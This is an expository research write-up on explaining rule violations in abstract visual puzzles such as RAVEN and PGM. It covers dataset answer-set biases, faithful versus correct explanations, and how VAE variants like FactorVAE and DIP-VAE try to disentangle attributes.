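# Explaining Rule Violations in Visual Puzzles with Disentangled Representations

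## The puzzles, the representations and the explanation sought

Abstract visual reasoning puzzles, common in intelligence tests, show a set of simple images and ask for the rule behind them. Neural networks solve some of these puzzles very well, but they pick out an image without indicating which of its properties determined the choice. One way to find the reason is to have the network first convert each image into a short list of numbers, with separate numbers for colour, size, shape and other properties. If the separation works, an image that breaks the rule should stand out in the numbers for one property, and an explanation of the network's choice can name that property.

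An example puzzle is a grid of nine images, in three rows of three, each showing a single shape on a grey background. The top row has three red shapes, the middle row has three blue ones, and the bottom row has two white shapes followed by a black one. The shapes are squares, circles and triangles of several sizes, arranged in no particular order, and the smallest happens to be in the last image. Most people will soon see that the shapes in each row should be the same colour, so the last one should be white.

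Each image in such a puzzle is a panel. An attribute, often called a "factor of variation" in the literature, is a property that the puzzle's maker varied, here colour, shape and size. The rule is the relation that the maker imposed on one or more attributes, here constant colour within a row. The black panel is the rule-breaking panel because it does not follow the rule that the other panels share. Shape and size follow no rule and serve only to distract.

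### Completing a grid and finding the odd one out

The best-known puzzles of this kind are Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the bottom-right panel of the grid is missing. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) describes the classical form, which has eight context panels and up to eight candidate answers. The panels follow hidden rules, such as constancy, progression or a logical operator, which may apply along rows, columns or sometimes diagonals. Only one candidate satisfies every rule.

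An odd-one-out puzzle shows all its panels, and the task is to point to the one that breaks the pattern. In the collection that Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe, each puzzle has four to six panels, and all but one of them share up to three properties from among colour, rotation, shape and size. The odd panel differs from the rest in every property that they share. So when the others share both colour and size, either attribute correctly explains why the panel is odd.

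The two forms are closely related. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, built 3×3 completion puzzles in which one, two or three attributes stay constant along each row. They made the wrong answers by altering the right one until it no longer fitted the rules. Filling the gap with one of these wrong answers produces a grid like the one above, with a rule-breaking panel whose position is known. However, the procedure also picks new values for the attributes that follow no rule, so a wrong answer may differ from the right one in both size and colour even though only the colour breaks a rule.

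A panel is odd only in comparison with other panels. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, give an example with four objects, one green and three purple, whose shapes, textures and sizes come in pairs. Any of the first three objects could seem odd without the fourth, because the first is the only large one, the second the only green one and the third the only triangle. The fourth object matches every unpaired property except green, which leaves the second as the odd one out. An explanation of a rule violation therefore has to refer to the other panels too.

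### From an image to latent codes

An encoder is a neural network that turns the pixels of one panel into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Each number is a latent code, and the whole list is the panel's representation. A second model, the solver, uses the representations of all the panels to choose an answer or a panel that breaks a rule.

Many of the encoders in this field come from variational autoencoders, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. A variational autoencoder pairs the encoder with a second network, the decoder. For a given panel, the encoder produces a range of likely values for each latent code, and the decoder turns values drawn from those ranges back into an image. Training adjusts both networks so that the rebuilt image resembles the original, and it requires no labels such as "white" or "small". Because there are far fewer codes than pixels,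 the encoder must keep the information most useful for rebuilding the image, such as the shape's position, size and colour. The training objective also contains a term that constrains the codes, and researchers modify this term to encourage the codes to represent separate attributes.

An encoder can reconstruct images well without representing each attribute separately. Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 encoders of this general type. The encoders' reconstructions were mostly good, but their scores for separating the attributes varied widely.

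For example, let *b* be the brightness of a shape, 0 for black and 1 for white, and let *s* be its size. Encoder A returns *b* and *s*. Encoder B returns (*b* + *s*)/√2 and (*b* − *s*)/√2. A decoder can recover brightness and size from either pair, so the two encoders can support equally good reconstructions. Suppose a black shape replaces the white one of the same size that belongs in the last panel. Encoder A's first code falls by 1 and its second doesn't change, while both of encoder B's codes fall by about 0.71. A change of size also moves both of B's codes, one up and one down. Neither of B's codes can therefore be accurately named "colour" or "size", although together they determine both.

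*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) describes latent codes as sliders that one can set to produce every combination of attributes. This is a helpful way to picture what encoder A achieves, with one slider changing the shape's colour and another its size. The combinations have to be possible, however. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) give the example of fruit photographs, where type and colour are different ideas but colour depends on type, so parts of the representation end up relating to both. A puzzle's maker can avoid this problem by sampling each attribute independently, which is usually not an option with ordinary photographs.

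### What counts as disentangled

A disentangled representation is one in which each attribute has its own place, as in encoder A. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition, but most discussions start from three criteria. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, call them modularity, compactness and explicitness:

- **Modularity:** each latent code carries information about at most one attribute. Encoder B fails here.
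- **Compactness:** each attribute occupies only one latent code, or a few.
- **Explicitness:** a simple operation, such as a linear formula, recovers the value of an attribute from the codes.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, independently arrived at nearly the same list, naming the properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Their "disentanglement" means only modularity, which is easy to miss when comparing scores across papers.

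Explicitness requires that information be both present and easy to extract. Suppose that a shape is a circle when two codes are both high or both low, and a square when one is high and the other low. The codes then determine the shape completely, but no straight line through the space of codes separates the circles from the squares. Ridgeway and Mozer count such a representation as less explicit than one in which a line can separate them. The basic definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) requires the information to be present but does not require linearity.

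Modularity has more general support than compactness, for which the usual counterexample is rotation. If a single code stores a shape's orientation as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, two shapes at 359 degrees and 1 degree receive values 358 apart, although their orientations differ by only 2 degrees. Ridgeway and Mozer propose two codes, the sine and the cosine of the angle, which place these shapes about 0.035 apart and shapes that point in opposite directions 2 apart. The choice affects explanations. If a rule keeps orientation constant along a row and the solver measures how far each panel lies from its expected value, a single code would make this 2-degree difference look like a gross violation.

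The same difficulty seems to arise in trained models. Eastwood and Williams trained four kinds of model on images of a teapot in varying poses and colours, and found several codes that resembled the sine or cosine of the teapot's rotation angle. Even the most compact model spread that angle over three codes. Ridgeway and Mozer also object on practical grounds that forcing a network towards a minimal code leaves it few acceptable solutions, so training may get stuck at a poor one.

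Higgins and colleagues deal with the dispute by defining disentanglement in terms of subspaces. A representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which responds to only one kind of change in the world. A subspace may have any number of dimensions, so colour could take up one as a hue or three as amounts of red, green and blue. The definition also rules out some separations that look natural. Rotation in three dimensions has to stay in a single subspace because it cannot be divided into one independent part per axis. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order. Whether a representation is disentangled also depends on which attributes are chosen. Horizontal and vertical position can count as two attributes or as one, and a representation may be disentangled under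 one choice and entangled under the other. In a puzzle, the maker makes this choice when listing the attributes.

*A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) likewise treats modularity and explicitness as the defining properties. Ridgeway and Mozer do grant that compactness makes a representation easier to interpret, and Higgins and colleagues note that most recent methods and metrics at the time assumed it. For explaining a rule violation, though, an attribute that spans two or three codes does little harm if one knows which codes they are and treats them together. A failure of modularity is worse, because it is then unclear which attribute to name. A concept can therefore be defined as a latent code, or a small group of codes, that is supposed to carry one attribute.

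### The explanation, correct or faithful

A full explanation of a rule violation identifies the panel, the concept and the rule. For the grid above, the explanation would be that the colour of the last panel in the bottom row breaks the rule that colour is constant along each row. The concept is needed to show which property of the panel is wrong, and the rule to show what that property should have been. Black is a mistake here only because the other two panels in the row are white and the rows above show that colour stays constant within a row.

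Such an explanation can describe the puzzle correctly without describing how the solver chose its answer. Suppose that the rule-breaking panels in a solver's training puzzles tended to contain small shapes, and that the solver learned to pick the panel with the smallest one. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without using the intended rule. In the grid above, the solver correctly picks the last panel. The statement "this panel is black in a white row" is then a correct explanation, because it names the panel and the attribute that the maker changed. But it is not faithful, because a faithful explanation must name what the solver's choice depended on, which was size. The statement "this panel has the smallest shape" is faithful but incorrect, because size is not the attribute that the maker changed.

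The vocabulary comes from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that also distinguishes faithfulness from giving the true argument for an answer, since a model may reach the same answer by different reasoning. In visual puzzles there is a considerable risk of mistaking a correct explanation for a faithful one, because the correct explanation is usually also plausible. A reader who sees a black shape in a white row has little reason to suspect that the model relied on size.

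Lampinen and colleagues showed experimentally that a correct choice reveals little about how an agent made it. They used reward to train software agents to pick the odd object in a simulated room. During training, the odd object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could find it by any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, and the agents tended to choose by colour. The researchers also trained further groups on the same task, each of which had to predict sentences that explained the answer by one fixed attribute. In the test, these agents chose by the attribute in their sentences more than 85% of the time. The groups therefore relied on different attributes, even though all had been rewarded for choosing the same object. The percentages are rough because each condition had only three training runs, but the groups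 clearly differed.

We can't assume that other models prefer colour either. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) asked three vision-language models, which take both images and text, to pick the odd one out from sets of three to six objects. One object differed from the rest only in colour and another only in shape, so either answer was defensible and the choice showed which attribute the model used. Across this and two related tasks, the models moderately preferred shape. In the odd-one-out task, the strength of that preference varied with the model, the number of objects, and whether the objects were presented as pictures or descriptions. Such tests show which attribute a model prefers when attributes conflict. They are weaker evidence about a puzzle in which the attributes agree, because a model might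 use several at once.

Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. One proxy is prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the grid, an observer can test this by painting the last shape white without changing its size. The colour explanation predicts that the solver will stop picking that panel, while the size explanation predicts that it will keep picking it. If the solver still picks the panel, colour alone cannot account for its choice. Colour may still have contributed, since the small size could be enough for a solver that weighs both attributes.

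## Choosing puzzles whose rule-breaking panel is known

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires experiments on the solver, but whether it is correct depends only on the puzzle. Anyone can check correctness by looking up which panel and which attribute the maker changed, so the answer key must record both. If it gives only the odd panel's position, an explanation that identifies the right panel but cites its size will pass even when the maker changed its colour.

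Labelling the attribute afterwards, from the finished puzzle, is a poor substitute. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out that any candidate answer to a matrix puzzle can in principle be justified, because the instructions never define what makes an answer appropriate. For generated puzzles, an answer is correct if it fits the process that produced the puzzle, and a person who labels the picture later has to guess that process.

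A procedure for making puzzles avoids the guesswork because it must fix the rule before anyone draws a panel. Such procedures predate the software that now runs them. According to the survey *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023), Hornke and Habon hired university students in 1986 to construct 648 matrices by choosing at random from short lists of rules, directions and ways of combining rules in one panel.

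### What the main sets record

Barrett and colleagues built their Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) from triples of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. The triple [progression, shape, colour], for example, makes the grey value of the shapes increase along the rows or columns. The five relations are progression, the logical operators AND, OR and XOR, and "consistent union", in which three panels take their values from a common set in any order. The objects are shapes or lines, and the attributes are size, type, colour, position and number. For each puzzle, the generator picks one to four triples and chooses values that obey them. It holds the other attributes constant or varies them at random as a distraction, making sure the random values create no further meaningful relation.

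*Slot Abstractors* (2024) reports that each of PGM's eight versions has 1.2 million training puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. The versions differ in how the test puzzles depart from the training ones. A panel can hold up to 16 objects, which is awkward for an encoder meant to have one concept for colour and one for size.

For training, Barrett and colleagues record each puzzle's rules as a string of 12 binary digits, one for each kind of object, attribute and relation. The string loses information because it merges all the triples in a puzzle. A puzzle in which the colour of the shapes progresses and the type of the lines follows XOR has the same string as one in which the colour of the lines progresses and the type of the shapes follows XOR. The string also describes only the matrix, so anyone who inserts a wrong answer has to work out separately which attribute's rule it breaks.

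RAVEN, a set from 2019, has tidier panels and more useful labels. Shi, Li and Xue (2024), in *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning*, describe its seven layouts: a single central object, two objects side by side, two objects one above the other, one object inside another, a grid inside a larger object, a 2×2 grid and a 3×3 grid. Each layout has 10,000 puzzles. The rules act on type, size, colour, and number or position, and there are four of them:

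- **Constant:** the value stays the same along the row.
- **Progression:** the value changes by a fixed step.
- **Arithmetic:** the third value is the sum or difference of the first two.
- **Distribution of three:** each row contains the same three values in some order.

RAVEN labels every attribute with its own rule, so the pairing that PGM's string loses is still there.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe odd-one-out puzzles from two sets, G1 and S1. Each panel shows one central object, and the odd panel differs from the others in every property they share. Removing any panel other than the odd one must leave a group that shares fewer properties.

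*A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2022) presents odd-one-out puzzles with more complicated rules. Each puzzle in its set, Compositional Visual Relations, has four panels. Three follow a reference rule and the fourth follows an "odd rule" that contradicts it. The nine elementary relations concern shape, position, size, colour, rotation, flip, count, whether one object is inside another and whether two objects touch. The set has one rule for each of these and 94 more that combine up to four relations. If a rule concerns size and shape, the odd rule can differ from it only in size or shape, so the generator always has a record of the attributes that matter.

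Having both simple and combined rules helps in judging explanations. Zerroug and colleagues tested models that scored above 80% on a combined rule on the elementary rules it contained. The models did worse on these, which suggests that they had not solved the combined puzzles by breaking them into parts. An explanation that listed the elementary rules would have described the puzzle correctly but probably would not have been faithful to how the models solved it.

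### Turning a matrix into an odd-one-out puzzle

Shi and colleagues make odd-one-out puzzles from RAVEN by filling the bottom-right corner with a wrong answer from the candidate set. In their example, a black object replaces a white one, so colour is the attribute to name. The replacement always breaks at least one rule, because only one candidate is right. It may break several, in which case the record should list every attribute that breaks a rule.

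This procedure always puts the odd panel in the bottom-right corner. That was not a problem in the experiment, because Shi and colleagues had trained their solver only to predict missing panels. A solver trained directly on these puzzles could learn to always pick the last panel. Spreading the changes over all nine positions would prevent this, but it requires generating new replacements, because RAVEN supplies wrong answers only for that corner.

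Some rules also don't determine which panel is at fault. Each number in the table below is the number of objects in a panel, and the rows above the bottom one are assumed to show the rule clearly. A panel could be at fault if changing it alone would make the row obey the rule again.

| Rule | Bottom row as made | After the change | Panels that could be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 4 | Last |
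| Progression by one | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | Last |
| Distribution of 1, 2 and 4 | 4, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 4 | First or last |
| Arithmetic (first plus second) | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | Any |

In the arithmetic row, changing the first panel to 2 or the second to 3 fixes the row just as well as restoring the last panel to 3. XOR in PGM has the same problem. For distribution of three, the maker can avoid it by using a value from outside the set, such as 5. For arithmetic and XOR, it is safer to ask only which row breaks the rule, or to leave these puzzles out. The matrices of van Steenkiste and colleagues, made from the dSprites and 3dshapes image collections, don't have this problem because they use only the constancy rule.

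### Answer sets that give the answer away

The candidate answers to a matrix puzzle can reveal which of them is right. Suppose the right answer is a small white circle, and the maker produces each wrong answer by changing one of its attributes. The candidates then include a small white square, a small black circle and a large white circle. Most candidates are small, most are white and most are circles, so a solver can find the right answer by combining the most common values, without looking at the matrix.

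Barrett and colleagues devised a test for this. They trained a standard image-recognition network on the eight candidates without the rest of the puzzle. Such a "context-blind" model should do no better than chance (12.5%) unless the candidates themselves contain clues to the answer.

Hu and colleagues got a context-blind model close to the best accuracy then reported on RAVEN, according to *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026). High scores on RAVEN are therefore weak evidence that a solver uses the rules. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give the example of CoPINet, which was almost perfect on RAVEN but did much worse on the repaired version.

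Hu and colleagues made that repaired version, I-RAVEN, by generating new wrong answers with an attribute bisection tree, which starts from the right answer and splits the candidates on one attribute at a time. Splitting on shape, then size, then colour produces eight candidates, of which half have the right shape, half the right size and half the right colour, so no combination is more typical than any other. Shi and colleagues report that models trained only on I-RAVEN's candidates score close to chance.

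The repair makes it harder to convert matrices into puzzles with a single correct explanation. In the tree just described, three of the seven wrong answers differ from the right one in one attribute, three in two and one in all three. A wrong answer picked at random will therefore have more than one changed attribute in four cases out of seven, so one has to select replacements that change only one.

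A converted puzzle no longer shows the candidate set, so a solver can't exploit the original bias. But the rule-breaking panels might still look different from the others, for example by having smaller shapes on average. To check for this, one can adapt the context-blind test by training a model to score each panel without seeing the rest. If the model finds the rule-breaking panel among nine more often than one time in nine, the panel itself contains cues that distinguish it from the others.

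### More than one defensible odd panel

*Odd One Out* (Khovanova, 2018) asks which of a cow, a hen, a pig and a sheep is the odd one out. The expected answer is the hen, the only bird. But people have also told Khovanova, correctly, that the pig is the only one whose meat is not kosher, that "sheep" is the only word without three letters, and that "cow" is the only word with its letters in alphabetical order. She quotes a complaint by the puzzle writer Martin Gardner that such questions penalise brighter students, who waste time working out which difference seemed most obvious to the person who designed the test.

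The same thing can easily happen in a generated puzzle. Suppose that the maker wants one panel to differ in shape, and lets colour and size vary at random:

| Panel | Shape | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Square | White | Large |
| B | Square | White | Small |
| C | Square | Black | Large |
| D | Circle | White | Large |

The maker changed D, but C is the only black panel and B the only small one. A could also be the odd one out, because it is the only panel with nothing unusual about it. Khovanova designed a similar puzzle with five figures, and her readers generally thought the plain figure was the odd one. A solver can reasonably pick C because of its colour, but both its choice and its explanation will be wrong according to the answer key.

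The condition on G1 and S1 excludes this puzzle because three groups of three panels each share one property. It would allow a version in which D is a black circle and C is white, since A, B and C would then share two properties and no other group would share more than one. But B would still be the only small panel. The condition settles such cases by counting attributes, which treats them all as equally important. One of Khovanova's readers argued for colour, saying that people perceive it before form, while the vision-language models that Allen and colleagues tested tended to favour shape.

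Accidents like these are common when attributes have few values. If an attribute takes each of *k* values with equal probability, independently in each of four panels, the chance that exactly three panels agree is 4(*k* − 1)/*k*³. In a quarter of these cases, the panel that differs is the intended odd one, so there is no rival. With three values, the chance of a rival odd panel is about 22%. With three such attributes, about 53% of puzzles would be ambiguous. More values or more panels make rivals much less likely. For a single attribute, the chance falls to about 3% with ten values, or to 4% with three values and six panels.

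Zerroug and colleagues acknowledge that a randomly chosen colour can make the wrong image look odd in their benchmark, so they give the model an extra input that identifies the rule. This makes sense for measuring how well a model learns, but it gives away part of the explanation. If the extra input already identifies size as the relevant property, the solver achieves little by naming it.

A puzzle can also be ambiguous because changing one attribute changes another. One figure in Khovanova's puzzle has no frame, and a reader pointed out that it therefore has one colour where the others have two. Similarly, adding an object to a panel changes the total brightness of its pixels, and Zerroug and colleagues suspect that some models solve the counting rule by adding up the pixels. The puzzle's maker would record only the count, so an explanation that named the count would be correct but not faithful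 to how such a model found the answer.

### Attributes varied as noise

RAVEN and I-RAVEN deliberately vary some attributes to make the puzzles harder. In the four layouts without grids, objects may have random rotations. In the layouts with grids, the objects in one panel can also differ in colour and occupy different cells. Shi and colleagues show a puzzle whose answer must contain two pentagons of a certain size, in any colour, rotation or position. Many images would be acceptable, but only one of them is among the candidates.

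This matters for a solver that predicts what a panel should look like and compares the prediction with the actual panel. The two may differ considerably even if the panel follows every rule. If the solver bases its explanation on that difference, it could report a wrong rotation in a panel that has nothing wrong with it.

To see how much the noise affects accuracy, Shi and colleagues removed the variation in colour and rotation from the grid layouts but kept the variation in position. On I-RAVEN, the accuracy of their own solver, RAISE, rose from 71.3% to 97.9% for the 2×2 grid and from 78.7% to 93.2% for the 3×3 grid, even though it had rule labels for only 20% of the clean training puzzles, compared with all of the noisy ones. However, another solver, ALANS, did worse on the clean 2×2 grids (55.3%) than on the noisy ones (66.4%). Shi and colleagues attribute the large gains to training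 without wrong answers, which gives solvers less information about which variation matters.

It is better to control the random variation in a puzzle than to remove it all. If every attribute except the changed one stays constant, a solver can find the odd panel by looking for any difference, without separating colour from size. In a four-panel puzzle, for example, the maker could make two panels white and two black, so that colour varies but no single panel stands out by its colour. The record should also list which attributes varied as noise, because an explanation that includes any of them is wrong.

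### The objection to fixed lists of attributes

All this assumes that the maker starts with a list of attributes. Spratley, Ehinger and Miller object to that assumption in *Unicode Analogies*. In their view, PGM and RAVEN treat a scene as if it had only one right description, made up of simple objects with fixed attributes. A solver can learn to produce that description once and then never has to work out what is important in a particular puzzle. People, by contrast, see the same thing in different ways depending on the context.

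Their own puzzles use characters from the world's writing systems. The same character may be an example of a closed outline in one puzzle and of a certain number of dots in another, and only the other panels show which feature is relevant. Each puzzle has five context panels, four possible answers and a single rule. Some versions use different characters for training and testing, so a solver can't rely on having seen the test characters before.

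The objection is serious for explaining rule violations. An encoder trained on RAVEN learns from thousands of similar images that vary in colour, size and shape, and it may well learn a separate concept for each property. If it does, correct explanations on RAVEN are little evidence that the method could find the relevant concept in unfamiliar images.

But an explanation can only be checked against a list, and Unicode Analogies has one too. Its first author labelled over 2,500 characters by hand, with an average of 2.8 features per character and a maximum of 20. The software uses these labels to build the puzzles and to reject wrong answers that would complete an unintended rule. It can only do this for features that the author labelled, and Spratley and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee that every puzzle has exactly one valid answer. In RAVEN, the software chooses the attributes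 first and draws the image from them, so the record includes everything the software deliberately varied.

It therefore makes sense to check correctness on generated puzzles first, then use Unicode Analogies to test whether the method still works when the concepts are less obvious. When an explanation disagrees with a hand-made label, it is worth examining the disagreement before counting it as an error.

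### A checklist for choosing a set

RAVEN's single-object layout is a reasonable place to start, with changes at all nine positions and only the constant and progression rules. Random rotation is its main remaining nuisance. Whichever set one chooses, it should meet these conditions:

- The record gives the changed panel and every attribute in which that panel breaks a rule.
- Changing any other single panel would not repair the puzzle.
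- A model does no better than chance if it sees only the candidate answers, only one panel at a time, or only the panels' positions.
- No other panel stands out by accident in an attribute that was free to vary.
- The record lists the noise attributes.
- The solver receives no input that tells it which attribute matters.

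## Training a representation that separates attributes

A good puzzle dataset records the attributes of every panel, but the best-known methods for training an encoder don't use these records. They train the network on the images alone and add penalties for dependence between the codes. This makes the codes more independent, but they may not match the recorded attributes, because an encoder can satisfy every penalty while mixing colour and size. Preventing this requires further information, which can come from pairs of related images, labels or the puzzle's own rules.

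### The objective and its two kinds of penalty

Let *x* be a panel and *z* the vector of its latent codes *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on. For each code, the encoder returns a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance, and together these form *q*(*z*|*x*), the range of likely codes for that panel. The decoder supplies *p*(*x*|*z*), the probability of the panel given the codes. The prior, *p*(*z*), is a fixed reference distribution in which the codes are usually independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. In the notation of van Steenkiste and colleagues, training minimises a sum of three terms:

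loss = reconstruction error + λ₁*R*₁ + λ₂*R*₂

The reconstruction error is −log *p*(*x*|*z*), averaged over the panels and over codes drawn from *q*(*z*|*x*). *R*₁ penalises the codes of each panel separately, while *R*₂ penalises the distribution of codes over the whole training set. The two λs set the strength of the penalties.

In a variational autoencoder, *R*₁ is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. KL(*q*‖*p*) is the average of log(*q*/*p*) over values drawn from *q*, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For a single code with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence from the standard Gaussian is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). This is zero for a code that ignores the panel and always returns mean 0 and variance 1, and about 3.8 for a code with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. Because precise codes increase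 the divergence, training keeps them only where they improve the reconstruction enough to offset the increase.

The most common choice for *R*₂ is the total correlation. Let *q*(*z*) be the distribution of codes drawn from a randomly picked panel. The total correlation is KL(*q*(*z*)‖∏ⱼ *q*(*z*ⱼ)), which compares *q*(*z*) with a distribution in which each code keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. It measures every kind of dependence, not only linear correlation. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives an exact formula for Gaussian codes. For two codes with correlation ρ, it reduces to −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is about 0.14 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.83 when ρ is 0.9.

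### How the four methods differ

The β-VAE simply raises the weight of the KL term from 1 to a larger number, β. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain why this has both a good and a bad effect. Averaged over the panels, the KL term equals

KL(*q*(*z*)‖*p*(*z*)) + *I*(*x*; *z*).

The divergence measures how far the distribution of codes across all panels is from the prior, and reducing it pushes the dimensions of the code towards independence. The other part, mutual information, is how much information a code carries about its panel. Reducing it makes reconstructions worse and can cause the encoder to drop an attribute. In an example from Kim and Mnih, a β-VAE trained on simple two-dimensional shapes encoded horizontal position, vertical position and scale but not orientation, so no explanation based on that encoder could name orientation. A variant called AnnealedVAE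 starts with a tight limit on information and gradually relaxes it, so that the encoder can learn one attribute at a time.

FactorVAE, Kim and Mnih's own method, leaves the KL term at its usual weight and adds γ times the total correlation. The total correlation is hard to compute because *q*(*z*) combines the code distributions of every panel in the training set and, as *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) points out, has no analytic formula. Kim and Mnih estimate it with a second network, the discriminator. They take a batch of code vectors and shuffle each code separately across the batch, which preserves the individual values but removes any dependence between codes. The discriminator learns to distinguish the real vectors from the shuffled ones. If *D* is its estimated probability that a vector is real, the average of log(*D*/(1 − *D*)) over real vectors approximates the total correlation.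 When the discriminator cannot tell the two kinds of vector apart, *D* is 0.5 and the estimate is zero.

β-TCVAE has the same aim but needs no second network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the KL term into three parts: the mutual information, the total correlation, and the divergence of each individual code from its prior. They multiply only the total correlation by β. Since the other two parts keep a weight of 1, this amounts to FactorVAE with γ = β − 1. The difference lies in the estimate, which Chen and colleagues compute directly from each batch with a weighted formula. It is simpler to run but biased. They also tried removing the mutual information penalty completely, which made no significant difference and supports their view that the total correlation matters most.

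DIP-VAE instead uses a penalty that pushes the codes' covariance matrix towards that of a standard Gaussian, with variances of 1 and covariances of 0. According to *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), which introduced the method, matching the two matrices removes correlations between the codes' dimensions. Version I applies the penalty only to the means that the encoder returns, while version II applies it to codes drawn from the full distributions.

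| Method | Weight of the KL term | Added penalty | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β > 1 | None | Exact formula for each panel |
| FactorVAE | 1 | γ × total correlation | Discriminator network |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | (β − 1) × total correlation | Weighted batch estimate |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | λ_od × squared covariances + λ_d × squared distances of variances from 1 | Covariance matrix |

The weights in the table match the formulas in Wang, Chen and colleagues' survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022). Van Steenkiste and colleagues' summary gives the KL term a weight of 0 in FactorVAE and DIP-VAE, so anyone who implements these methods from that summary will leave out the KL term.

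The choice between total correlation and covariance matters for attributes that need more than one code. Suppose two codes store the sine and cosine of a shape's orientation, and all orientations are equally common. Their covariance is zero, so DIP-VAE permits this arrangement once the codes have the right scale. But the sine determines the cosine except for its sign, so the total correlation is high, and FactorVAE and β-TCVAE will tend to break up a good representation. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) reserves the term "fully disentangled" for models that penalise dependence among all codes, and turns to partial disentanglement instead. This weaker requirement seems better suited to orientation. But DIP-VAE can fail to penalise real entanglement. For example, if one code is a standard Gaussian and another is its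 square, their covariance is zero even though the first completely determines the second.

The two versions of DIP-VAE also treat unused codes differently. Encoders often have about ten codes, while a panel with one object may have only four or five attributes. Version I requires the mean of every code to vary, so the spare codes must store information, and an attribute may be split across several codes. Version II lets a spare code reach a variance of 1 through random noise alone. The 2017 paper therefore recommends version II when there are more codes than attributes.

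The solver usually receives the means rather than random draws, which gives Version I an advantage. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) found that stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the drawn codes but raised that of the means. Version I was the exception because it penalises the means directly. With the other methods, a low penalty during training does not guarantee that the solver's inputs are independent.

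Shapes have no natural order, but a Gaussian code has to place squares, circles and triangles along a line, as though one lay between the other two. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) applies the total correlation penalty to codes that each select one option from a fixed set, which looks like a better fit for shape.

### Why images alone cannot settle the matter

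All these methods reward independence, but Locatello and colleagues proved that independent codes need not correspond to the true attributes. If the attributes are independent and continuous, infinitely many other sets of independent codes produce exactly the same images but mix every attribute into every code. A method trained only on the images can't distinguish these sets from the true attributes.

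Encoders A and B from the first example show how this happens. Let *b* be a shape's brightness and *s* its size, now measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that they are independent standard Gaussians. Encoder A returns *b* and *s*. Encoder B returns

*u* = (*b* + *s*)/√2 and *v* = (*b* − *s*)/√2.

These are the original axes turned by 45 degrees, with one of them reversed, which doesn't affect the argument. The probability density of a pair (*b*, *s*) is

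(1/2π) exp(−(*b*² + *s*²)/2).

The joint density of *b* and *s* depends only on *b*² + *s*², the squared distance from the centre. Since *u*² + *v*² = *b*² + *s*², the rotated codes *u* and *v* have the same density, so they are also independent standard Gaussians. Their total correlation is zero and their covariance matrix is the identity. A decoder can undo the rotation and produce the same images.

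The two encoders are nevertheless very different when it comes to explaining a rule. Here are their codes for a row of three panels with the same brightness and increasing size:

| Panel | A: brightness | A: size | B: *u* | B: *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, small | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Light, medium | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Light, large | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The brightness is constant along the row, but both of B's codes vary, so a solver that looks for a constant code won't find the rule.

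The general proof extends this trick to attributes that aren't Gaussian. It converts each attribute into a standard Gaussian with a one-to-one transformation, applies a rotation that mixes them all, and then reverses the transformations. The resulting codes have the same distribution as the original attributes, so choosing a prior that changes under rotation, such as a uniform distribution over a square, doesn't help.

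The theorem doesn't cover attributes with only a few values, which are common in puzzles, but the same ambiguity can arise. Suppose colour is black or white and size is small or large, with all four combinations equally likely. One code could store the colour, and another could store whether the panel is either small and black or large and white. These codes are independent and together determine the panel completely, but changing only the colour changes both codes.

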